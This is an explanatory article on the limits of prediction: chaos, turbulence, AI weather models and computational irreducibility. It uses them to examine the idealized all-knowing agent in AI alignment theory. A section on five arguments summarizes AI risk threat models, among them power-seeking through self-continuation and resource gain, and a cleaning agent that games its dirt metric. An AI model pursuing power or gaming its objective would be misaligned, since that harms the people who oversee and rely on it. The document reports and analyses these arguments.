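# Limits on prediction and the idealized agent in AI alignment arguments

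## The all-knowing maximizer and why alignment theory uses it

AI alignment is the problem of giving artificial agents the goals people intend them to have. Much of the field's theory concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers cannot examine these systems, so they reason from an idealized agent that has definite goals, predicts the outcome of each option, and chooses the best one. The extreme case is the omniscient maximizer, which knows the exact consequences of every available action and takes the action whose consequences it values most.

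No physical agent can be an omniscient maximizer. In chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. For some processes, the only way to learn the result is to run them. Every real forecaster is also part of the world it forecasts, and a forecast can change the events it concerns. How much these limits matter for alignment depends on which features of the ideal each argument depends on.

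### Agents, policies and expected utility

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. People, robots and programs qualify, and at a stretch so does a clock. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from everything it has seen and done so far. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, adds a world-model, which is the agent's account of how the world produces its observations and how its actions change things. This model can be wrong, as in Levine's example of a delivery drone that leaves a pizza in traffic because its map labels a highway as the customer's address.

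An agent that is unsure what will happen needs a way to compare its options, and the standard one is expected utility: the average of how much the agent values the possible outcomes of an action, weighted by their probabilities. For an action $A$,

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is a number for how much it values $o$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a small example. A walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and must decide about her umbrella. With it she stays dry but encumbered in any weather, which she values at 5. Without it she gets wet if it rains (0) and walks dry and free if it does not (10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$. She should take it. On four days in ten she will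 wish she had not, and the choice was still the right one.

An omniscient maximizer in her place would know whether it was going to rain, so it wouldn't need to average over the two possibilities. It would take the umbrella on wet days and leave it on dry ones. Over many walks it would get an average of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 10 = 7$, two units more than she can expect without perfect foresight.

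The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If they change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks the three outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The usual justification for such numbers is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. They assumed that the agent can compare any two lotteries; that its preferences never run in a circle; that small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse them; and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change its preference between them. For any such agent there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected $u$. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem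 does not require the agent to know which outcome will occur.

Russell and Norvig use a street accident to make the same distinction between choosing well and knowing what will happen. A man sees a friend across the Champs-Élysées, sees no traffic, and starts to cross. A cargo door that has fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet crushes him. They hold that crossing was rational, because rationality concerns expected success given what the agent has perceived. Crossing without looking would not have been rational, because looking is itself an action that raises expected success. They add that nobody could design an agent that always does what turns out to be right without a way to foresee the future.

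### Laplace's demon and the five assumptions

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. For such an intellect, he wrote in *Essay on probabilities*, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace used it mainly as a contrast with the human mind, which he said will always remain infinitely far from it. He argued that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance, which is why people need the theory of probability that his essay introduces. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), Neil Lawrence emphasizes this point about ignorance, calls the demon a straw man, and says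 it would need laws, data and computation.

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, put the same three into symbols. Let $x_0$ be the present state of a system and $\varphi_t$ the function that carries any state to the one that follows after a time $t$. To predict is to compute $y = \varphi_t(x_0)$. The demon knows $x_0$, knows $\varphi_t$, and can do the calculation arbitrarily fast for any $t$. The formula also has no term for the predictor and none for the effect of the prediction, which amounts to two more assumptions. An omniscient maximizer therefore needs all of the following:

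1. It knows the present state of the world exactly.
2. It knows the laws exactly, so that its model of how one state leads to the next is the true one.
3. It has unlimited computation, and can draw any consequence of what it knows, however long the chain.
4. It stands outside the world it predicts. It touches that world only through its observations and actions, and never has to model its own hardware or reasoning.
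5. Its predictions leave the predicted events alone. Nobody learns of the forecast and acts differently because of it.

These can fail separately, with different results. Frigg and colleagues gave the demon two apprentices, both with unlimited computation. The Senior Apprentice has the true law but only noisy observations. She assigns probabilities to the states the system might be in now and calculates how each would change. If the system is chaotic, she cannot name the state that will occur, but her probabilities stay as good as her information allows. The Freshman also has noisy observations, and his law is slightly wrong. In a simulation of fish density in a pond, measured as a fraction of the maximum, his equation was never off by more than 0.005 in a single weekly step. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 possible starting points through both equations. The two sets of probabilities still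 overlapped fairly well after four weeks, but after eight they had almost no overlap, and the Freshman was giving high probability to outcomes that did not happen.

Maximizing expected utility requires neither of the first two assumptions. An agent with imprecise knowledge of the present can assign probabilities to its possible states, and one that is unsure of the laws can, as Levine notes, treat them as another hidden fact to learn. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent's situation as a tree in which some forks are choices and others are chance events with fixed probabilities. He describes expected-utility maximization as the standard assumption about rationality in the AI safety literature, and as a substantive one. The definition does not require the agent's probabilities to be good, so the Freshman could maximize expected utility perfectly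 according to his own probabilities and still do terribly.

An exact maximizer has to update its beliefs perfectly and then search an exponentially large space of possible futures. Levine calls this reliance on unbounded computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table listing the right response to every sequence of observations would need about $35^{100}$ entries for chess alone, a number with 155 digits. The textbook model also keeps a weak version of the outside standpoint, since it separates the agent's acts from states of the world that the agent can't control.

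The objection that nobody can foresee the future applies to the omniscient maximizer. Most formal work in alignment is about a less extreme idealization, an expected-utility maximizer that is uncertain about the world but still could not be built, because it has unlimited computing power.

### Why theorists study agents that nobody could build

Alignment theorists use this idealized agent deliberately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, calls the method unbounded analysis. Researchers first work out how a program could solve the problem with a physically impossible amount of computing power, and consider efficiency later. He reasons that someone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power cannot solve it with a finite amount either, and is probably confused about what the work involves.

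Nate Soares, then the institute's director, illustrated the point with chess in MIRI's 2015 statement of its approach. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, correctly, that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. But part of his case was that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and no chess move does. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how to program a computer to play perfect chess by following every legal move and every reply to the end of every possible game, then working backwards to choose a move. No computer could finish that search, but the method showed that a machine could in principle play chess. Practical programs, up to the one that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, approximated the method by searching part of Shannon's tree of moves and estimating the rest.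 A programmer who knew only what Poe knew would have had no such method to approximate.

Soares thought that alignment was still at Poe's stage. In 2015 nobody knew how to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, even for a computer the size of Jupiter. Brute force works when a problem comes with a score. The program can test every hypothesis about what produces the score, then choose the actions that the surviving hypotheses predict will score highest. AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter specified, works roughly this way. The diamond problem has no such score, so the program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own predictions and keep track of them even after it learned that atoms have parts. Soares said explicitly that nobody intended to run the brute-force version. He wanted the concepts that practical methods would later need.

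Yudkowsky warns that assuming unlimited computing power can lead theorists astray. He distinguishes this assumption from other unrealistic ones, such as an agent that knows its environment perfectly or an environment that stands still while the agent thinks. Nobody can run an unbounded program, so errors that running the code would quickly reveal may go unnoticed. The theorist can also simplify away the confusing part of a problem. For example, if an agent deciding whether to build a successor can simulate it exactly, the problem is trivial. But the agent then has to be larger than its successor, and the example no longer includes the real difficulty of how to trust a mind one cannot fully predict. The theorist can also write a symbol for the hard part, such as all the effects an agent's actions have on its own hardware, and never explain how to calculate it. Yudkowsky considers it a bad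 sign when a paper was too easy to write.

Critics worry more about applying conclusions about the ideal agent to real systems. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, had twelve anonymous reviewers assess recent papers from the institute. One reviewer expected real agents to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic where it helps, and doubted that a puzzle about agents proving theorems about themselves had any bearing on such systems. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that heuristics approximate something, and that if that thing would not work, the approximation probably will not work well either. This is a good answer when the ideal agent fails, because a shortage of resources cannot explain the failure. It helps much less when the ideal agent succeeds, for example by finding an ingenious plan, because success with infinite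 computing power is weak evidence that a machine with a data centre would succeed too.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, describe the worry with a programmers' phrase, "abstractions leak": the details an abstraction omits cause problems in what people build on it. They also distinguish two uses for a theory of ideal agents. Researchers who want to build one safe system from the ground up need a theory that fits at least that system, but predicting how an arbitrary AI will behave, including one its own makers do not understand, requires a theory that fits every system. Most warnings about future AI are predictions of this second kind, so they need the more general theory.

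Relaxing the ideal even slightly can make such predictions less certain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an agent that reliably rejects an option only when another is better by more than some margin $\lambda$. Taking the umbrella is better by one unit, so if the walker's margin is two, an observer who knows all her probabilities and utilities still cannot tell whether she will take it.

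*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) raises another objection, which has little to do with foresight. It argues that rational choice theory assumes there is a correct way for people to make decisions, whereas alignment should start from what they actually care about.

### The five arguments

Discussions of why advanced AI might be dangerous or hard to control rely mainly on five arguments, each of which makes some use of an idealized agent.

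- The coherence argument begins with an agent whose preferences run in a circle, which will pay to trade its way around the circle and end up poorer than it started. Competition and training should weed such agents out and leave ones that behave as if they maximized expected utility, though Tarsney is among those who doubt the inference.

- The argument from superhuman long-range planning is that a machine able to out-think people could beat them from a far weaker position, and Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online guide to alignment theory, imagines one that captures the stock market within a month from a stake of $1,000. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, dispute that AI would win control in this way.

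- The power-seeking argument rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, serve almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom concluded that capable agents will tend to pursue those means whatever their makers had in mind, and later writers grouped most of them together as power.

- The argument from misspecified goals is that an agent pursues the measure of success its designers wrote down, which may differ from what they meant. Russell and Norvig's example is a cleaning agent, scored on the dirt it removes, that hauls in a fresh load every morning so as to have something to clean.

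- The argument from the unpredictability of the AI itself is that people cannot survey all the options a more capable agent will consider, and so cannot be sure they have blocked the harmful ones. Arbital's comparison is with someone in the tenth century trying to set an upper limit on the technology of the twentieth.

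## Chaos and the prediction horizon

An omniscient maximizer needs five things, and chaos makes exact knowledge of the present the hardest of them to obtain. Most everyday planning works with approximate knowledge, because a small error about the present usually leads to a small error about the future. In a chaotic system, small errors grow into large ones, and how far ahead anyone can forecast depends on how fast they grow.

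### The Lyapunov exponent

Take two copies of a system that obeys fixed laws and start them in almost the same state, a small distance $\delta_0$ apart. The system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if the copies typically separate exponentially, so that the gap grows by the same factor in each equal stretch of time:

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}.$$

The rate $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. Its formal definition is a long-run average for gaps too small to measure:

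$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta_0}.$$

A system is chaotic if $\lambda$ is positive and its motion stays within bounds. Because of the bounds, the gap between the two copies levels off once they are no more alike than two states picked at random.

Suppose a forecaster can measure the present to within $\delta_0$ and can tolerate an error of $\Delta$. The forecast fails at the time $T$ when $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$. Taking logarithms gives

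$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

If $\Delta$ is the typical distance between two random states, $T$ is the prediction horizon, after which a forecast of the exact state is no better than the system's long-run statistics. A stricter error tolerance makes $T$ shorter. Ganguly's *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) states essentially the same formula for an algorithmic agent and concludes that no algorithm can predict reliably beyond $T$. More computing power doesn't change $\lambda$ or $\delta_0$.

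The prediction horizon grows only logarithmically with the precision of the initial measurement. Measuring $m$ times more precisely adds $(\ln m)/\lambda$ to the horizon, however good the measurement already was. If errors double every day, a thousandfold improvement adds about ten days, and the next thousandfold improvement adds another ten. A forecast for a year ahead would need a starting error about $10^{110}$ times smaller than the tolerance. By contrast, the error of a clock that runs slightly fast grows in proportion to time, so a clock a thousand times more accurate stays within a minute of the right time for a thousand times as long.

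The Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. It lets researchers compare forecasts of very different systems, including forecasts by trained neural networks. To keep a forecast within tolerance for ten Lyapunov times, a forecaster must keep the starting error below about 1/22,000 of that tolerance. This limit must also cover any errors the model adds during the forecast, converted to an equivalent starting error.

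Since $\lambda$ is an average, some states are easier to forecast from than others. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates this with a small ring of possible starting points in a simple chaotic model. The ring keeps its size if it starts in one part of the model's range, but if it starts in another, it spreads until the forecaster can say almost nothing about where the system will go.

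### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, worked through a case simple enough to check by hand. Three disks of radius $R$ stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with a gap of at least $L$ between any two. A ball bounces between them without losing speed. A player wants to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible, which requires predicting where it will go.

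The growth of an error over one bounce takes four steps.

1. The ball approaches along a line that passes the disk's centre at a distance $b$. It strikes the disk at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R\sin\theta$.
2. A second ball on a parallel path, shifted sideways by a tiny amount $db$, strikes at a slightly different angle. The difference is $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$.
3. Each ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so their new directions differ by $2\,d\theta$.
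4. The balls travel at least $L$ to the next disk and drift apart by at least $2L\,d\theta$ on the way. Since $\cos\theta$ is never more than 1, that is at least $(2L/R)\,db$.

With $R = 2$ cm and $L = 5$ cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce, so the Lyapunov exponent is at least $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ per bounce. An error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ m, reaches $5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of the disk might miss it.

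| Position error at launch | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 11.9 |
| $10^{-17}$ metre | 21.9 |

Making the measurement a thousand times more precise, from a micrometre to a nanometre, extends the prediction by about four bounces. Skilled players of real pinball do much better than this, mostly by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the table.

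Quantum mechanics sets a minimum on the starting error. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more narrowly an object's position is fixed, the less definite its velocity must be, and an error in either one grows with each bounce. Heninger puts the minimum at the diameter of an atom. That is too high for an object as heavy as a pinball, since the principle allows errors as small as about $10^{-17}$ m for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second. An atom's width is more plausible as a practical limit, because the surfaces of the ball and the disks consist of jiggling atoms. The correction makes surprisingly little difference, because ten million times more precision only lets the player predict 22 bounces instead of 12.

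Heninger argues that the ball's wave function, the full quantum description that gives the probability of finding it in each place, spreads out at the same rate as the classical error. After enough bounces, it covers the whole table. Even a forecaster who calculated the wave function perfectly would then know the right probabilities but not where the ball will be.

### Lorenz's finite horizon for turbulence

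The meteorologist Edward Lorenz is best known for a chaotic model of three equations that he published in 1963. In that model, measuring the starting state more precisely always allows a longer forecast, though the precision required grows exponentially with the forecast's length. In 1969, however, he argued that some fluids, probably including the atmosphere, have a prediction horizon that no reduction in the starting error can extend, unless the error is exactly zero. Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect and points out that it was the subject of the 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

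This is because a turbulent fluid moves on many scales at once. Lorenz noted that errors at the scale of a low-pressure system double in roughly three days. Errors at the scale of its clouds double faster, and errors at the scale of the eddies inside them faster still. Errors at each scale then spread to the next larger one. Better instruments can remove the errors at one scale, but the errors that remain at smaller scales grow faster.

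A short calculation shows why the total time is finite. In the standard theory of turbulence, due to Andrei Kolmogorov, eddies of size $\ell$ move at a speed proportional to $\ell^{1/3}$. The time an eddy takes to turn over, its size divided by its speed, is then proportional to $\ell^{2/3}$. Halving the size multiplies the turnover time by $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63. Suppose an error takes about one turnover time to spoil the forecast at the next scale up. If the largest eddies turn over in a time $\tau$, an error that starts at an infinitely small scale reaches them after

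$$\tau\left(1 + 2^{-2/3} + 2^{-4/3} + \dots\right) = \frac{\tau}{1 - 2^{-2/3}} \approx 2.7\,\tau.$$

If $\tau$ were five days, the horizon would be about 13.5 days. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of every eddy down to a thousandth of the largest size would come within about three hours of that horizon, and all further improvements together would add only those three hours.

The sum converges only if small eddies are energetic enough. *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) examines how this depends on the energy spectrum, which is the distribution of a flow's kinetic energy across scales. Lorenz used a spectrum in which energy falls as the $-5/3$ power of the wavenumber (the number of waves in a given distance), which leads to the factor of 0.63. With a steeper spectrum, the small eddies are weaker and slower. At a power of $-3$, the simple scaling gives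 every scale the same turnover time, so the sum grows without limit.

Leung and colleagues also addressed an apparent contradiction. Lorenz's model was two-dimensional and had a finite prediction horizon, yet mathematicians have proved that two-dimensional viscous flow can be predicted arbitrarily far ahead if the starting error is small enough. For spectra shallower than $-3$, however, making the error small enough requires knowing the flow down to the scale where viscosity smooths out the eddies, and no weather model comes close to resolving that scale.

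*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) covers both kinds of unpredictability with a growth rate that depends on the size of the error. In ordinary chaos the rate is constant while errors are small. In turbulence it rises as errors shrink, as $\lambda(\delta) = c/\delta^2$ for some constant $c$. The error then grows according to $d\delta/dt = \lambda(\delta)\,\delta = c/\delta$, and solving for the time it takes to reach $\Delta$ gives

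$$T = \frac{\Delta^2 - \delta_0^2}{2c}.$$

As $\delta_0$ goes to zero this approaches $\Delta^2/2c$, whereas the logarithmic formula for ordinary chaos goes to infinity.

Viscosity eventually restores ordinary chaos, so extreme precision would in principle help again. The error would have to be below roughly $e^{-\sqrt{Re}}$ of the flow's speed, where $Re$, the Reynolds number, measures how far the flow's momentum outweighs its viscosity. For the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, $Re$ is about 230 million, which puts the threshold at a decimal point followed by about 6,500 zeros, far below the random motion of air molecules.

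Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, asked whether this molecular motion alone could make turbulence unpredictable. They used a shell model, which represents the flow at each scale by a single number, with each scale half the size of the one before. They started many runs from an identical state and changed only the molecular noise. The runs diverged first at the smallest scales and then at larger and larger ones. With values typical of air near the ground, each scale above about 10 cm became random after 3.4 turnover times, which is about 17 minutes for eddies a kilometre across. The strength of the noise did not affect that time. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) reports the same mechanism in a different simplified chain.

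Nobody has shown that the full equations of fluid flow behave this way. Palmer wrote in 2024 that the mathematical question was open, and *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025) adds that researchers had not tested for this behavior in the full three-dimensional equations, even in simulation. Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer, concludes that a real butterfly cannot cause a tornado, because friction between molecules dominates at such a small scale. That may be right, but it would help forecasters little, because they also lack exact data on clouds and gusts far larger than a butterfly.

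The usual estimate of the prediction horizon for weather is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. Lorenz's 1969 model gave slightly more than two weeks. More recent simulations, which the paper also reviews, put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

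### AI weather models

Weather forecasting directly tests whether a better predictor can get past the horizon. AI weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather are neural networks trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. They learn to predict the atmosphere a few hours to a day ahead, and forecasters feed each prediction back into the model to forecast further ahead. On many measures they beat the best physics-based models for up to ten days, and they run at least ten thousand times faster.

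Errors in AI weather models do not grow the way errors in the atmosphere should. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig shrank the usual starting errors by a factor of 1,000 and compared Pangu-Weather with physics-based models. The errors grew rapidly in the physics-based models, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but slowly in Pangu-Weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Each model produced 50 five-day forecasts from a single date in June 2021. In all four, errors spread to larger scales. At a scale of about 400 km, NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of the spread of the physics-based ensemble and did not catch up. The other three began with spreads already near the maximum at that scale, so they could not show rapid growth there.

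In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the slow growth to coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few summary variables and ignoring its other details. They trained 12 networks of identical design on a standard chaotic test system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Some networks were trained on all the variables at every time step, and others on only the slow variables at longer intervals. The network trained on the most complete data reproduced the true Lyapunov exponents fairly well. The one trained on the coarsest data had an exponent about eight times too small for the slow variables, and its forecasts of those variables were about seven times more accurate.

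The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew rapidly, much as they do in a physics-based model, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the successful models learn the average effect of small, fast motions on the large ones without reproducing the errors that those motions amplify. This is a real advance in forecasting, but the small exponent describes how errors grow in the network, and small differences in the atmosphere still grow as fast as before.

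Vonich and Hakim's 2025 paper is the most serious challenge to the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they ran GraphCast and compared the forecast with the weather that followed. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error and adjusted those numbers to reduce it. After many repetitions, the average error at day 10 had fallen by 86%, and the error in every case had fallen by at least 77%. In 61 of the cases, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so the improved starting states were not unrealistic. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly, in which case Lorenz's cascade would matter less than meteorologists have thought.

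These forecasts started from states adjusted using the weather that followed, and the adjustments transferred poorly to another model. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its day-4 error fell by 21%, against 62% for GraphCast. Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), weakens the case further. This time they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast, separately for each of 36 dates. Changing about 90,000 numbers in the network, 0.25% of the total, again cut the day-10 error by 86%. If adjusting the model works as well as adjusting the starting state, the improvement is poor evidence that errors in the original weather data caused the forecast errors.

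Vonich and Hakim then kept a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. The benefit of the new starting states to GraphCast over ten days fell from 79% to 31%, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. They now say they are unsure whether the 30-day result reflects a longer limit on predicting the atmosphere or overfitting, where the adjustments fit one stretch of weather but don't generalize. It is still unsettled how far ahead the weather can be predicted in principle, and in practice nobody can find these starting states before the weather happens.

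### What stays predictable

Past the horizon, a forecaster can still make statistical predictions, assigning correct probabilities to the possible outcomes without knowing which one will occur. Lorenz (1975) defined climate as the collection of states the atmosphere takes over a long span, and treated predicting its statistics as a separate task from predicting the weather. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but forecasters can estimate the chance of rain well from decades of records.

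Within the prediction horizon, weather centres get probabilities from ensembles. They typically run 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and see how far the results spread. The narrower the spread, the more predictable the current state of the atmosphere. Palmer describes relief agencies that choose a threshold in advance and send food, medicine and shelter when the forecast probability of extreme weather exceeds it. They used to wait for the disaster, because single forecasts were too unreliable to act on. Like someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the agencies need good probabilities and some idea of how bad each kind of mistake would be.

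The statistics of some turbulent flows may be dependable despite the chaos. Bandak and colleagues tried two kinds of molecular noise and got the same probability distributions at large scales, so a forecaster would not need to know the details of the noise to estimate those probabilities correctly.

Averages over large areas and long periods also stay predictable for longer than the detail. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reported in 2015 that it could predict, months ahead, the monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The ocean changes slowly and retains information that the atmosphere loses. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) applies this principle in an AI model that predicts only the slowly varying parts of the weather, from two weeks to two months ahead. The model roughly matches ECMWF's physics-based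 ensemble overall and beats it on several measures in weeks five and six. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) reaches similar skill with a network that was trained on 10,000 years of simulated climate and forecasts the distant date in a single step.

Even good statistics require a sound model. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng et al., 2026) ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year. Some runs became unstable, some drifted away from a realistic climate, and some failed to reproduce the seasons. The models that remained stable tended to damp small-scale noise.

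Chaos does not limit the prediction of conserved quantities. Heninger's pinball never gains or loses speed, so after a thousand bounces a forecaster still knows its kinetic energy as well as at the start, despite having no idea where it is. Many other systems are either not chaotic or chaotic too slowly to matter. Tide tables are accurate years ahead. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but their Lyapunov time is around five million years, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries in advance.

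Some chaotic systems cannot be predicted even statistically. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two such cases. In non-stationary chaos, the probabilities themselves change unpredictably over time, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, each with its own statistics, depending on its starting state. If the differences between starting states that lead to different patterns are too small to measure, a forecaster may know the statistics of every pattern and still not know which ones apply.

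## The computational and physical cost of prediction

A forecaster who knew the exact state of the world and its exact laws would still have to compute what follows from them, even though chaos would no longer be an obstacle. For a planet on a simple orbit, a formula gives the position a thousand years from now almost as easily as the position tomorrow. For many other systems, the only known method is to compute the intervening steps one by one.

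### Rule 30 by hand

A cellular automaton is a row of black or white cells that all update together at each step. In an elementary cellular automaton, a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ elementary rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram ran all of them in 1981. In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, he recalls that he expected simple rules to behave simply but found that Rule 30 did not.

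With 1 for black and 0 for white, Rule 30 is

$$x_i' = x_{i-1} \oplus (x_i \lor x_{i+1}).$$

To apply it, check whether the left neighbour is black, and then whether at least one of the other two cells (the cell itself and its right neighbour) is black. If exactly one of the answers is yes, the cell is black at the next step. Starting from a single black cell, this gives:

| Step | Row | Centre cell |
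|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 |

The centre cell turns white at step 2 because it and its left neighbour were both black. It turns black again at step 3 because only its left neighbour was black. After that, the centre column looks random. The pattern is $2n+1$ cells wide at step $n$, so finding the centre cell by filling in every row up to that step means working out about $n^2$ cells, or about a million for step 1,000.

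Some complicated patterns can still be predicted without computing every step. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. A random starting row produces a pattern that looks about as disordered as Rule 30's, but the effects of different cells add up, and most of them cancel in pairs. After $2^k$ steps, a cell is black only if exactly one of the two cells $2^k$ places to its left and right was black at the start. A forecaster can therefore find a cell's colour 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) steps ahead by checking only two cells in the starting row.

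### Wolfram's claim and a later definition

Wolfram believes that nobody can find the result of Rule 30, a cellular automaton, with substantially less computation than running it takes. He calls such processes computationally irreducible. He argues that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. A brain or an AI that tries to predict one of them performs a computation of the same kind, so it has no general way to skip steps.

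As first stated, the claim was too vague to prove. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) objects that Wolfram never made clear what "as many steps of computation" means and gave no formal proof. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) also finds no exact formalization in Wolfram's book on the subject. Taken literally, the claim is false even for Rule 30. A cell's colour two steps ahead depends on five cells, so a program with a 32-entry table can advance two steps at a time, and one with a table of about two million entries can advance ten. Wolfram allowed for "superficial reducibility" of this sort, but *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld) points out that he did not clearly distinguish it from true reducibility.

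In 2013 Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a definition based on how the amount of work grows with the number of steps. Let $f(n)$ be the state of a process after $n$ steps. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's summary, a program that computes $f(n)$ by going through all the earlier states is irreducible if it meets two conditions:

1. No other program computes $f(n)$ with a lower order of growth in running time.
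2. Any other program that computes $f(n)$ must pass through approximations of $f(1), \dots, f(n-1)$ on the way, each close enough that a very short calculation recovers the exact state.

Tabatabaei Ghomi's example of a process that fails this test is a colony of bacteria that doubles every generation. Counting the births one by one over $n$ generations takes $2^n - 1$ additions. Doubling the total each generation takes $n$ operations, and calculating $2^n$ directly takes about $\log n$, without computing each generation.

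This definition is precise, but it describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit. Two programs with the same order of growth can differ a thousandfold in speed at every $n$ that anyone cares about. Krumm and Müller add that it is unclear how many functions meet the definition.

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 has no computational shortcut. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered 10,000 dollars for the answer to each of three questions about its centre column, which ask whether it ever becomes periodic, whether the two colours are equally common on average, and whether finding the $n$th cell takes effort at least proportional to $n$. He reported no repetition in the first billion steps. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the column never settles permanently on one colour, but did not exclude a repeating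 cycle of length two or more. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out one family of very simple shortcuts by showing that a machine that reads the binary digits of $n$ from last to first and then outputs the colour would need at least 8,191 internal states. Even if finding the $n$th cell does take effort at least proportional to $n$, a method could still be much faster than the obvious one, which computes $n^2$ cells.

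### Undecidable, provably slow and apparently slow

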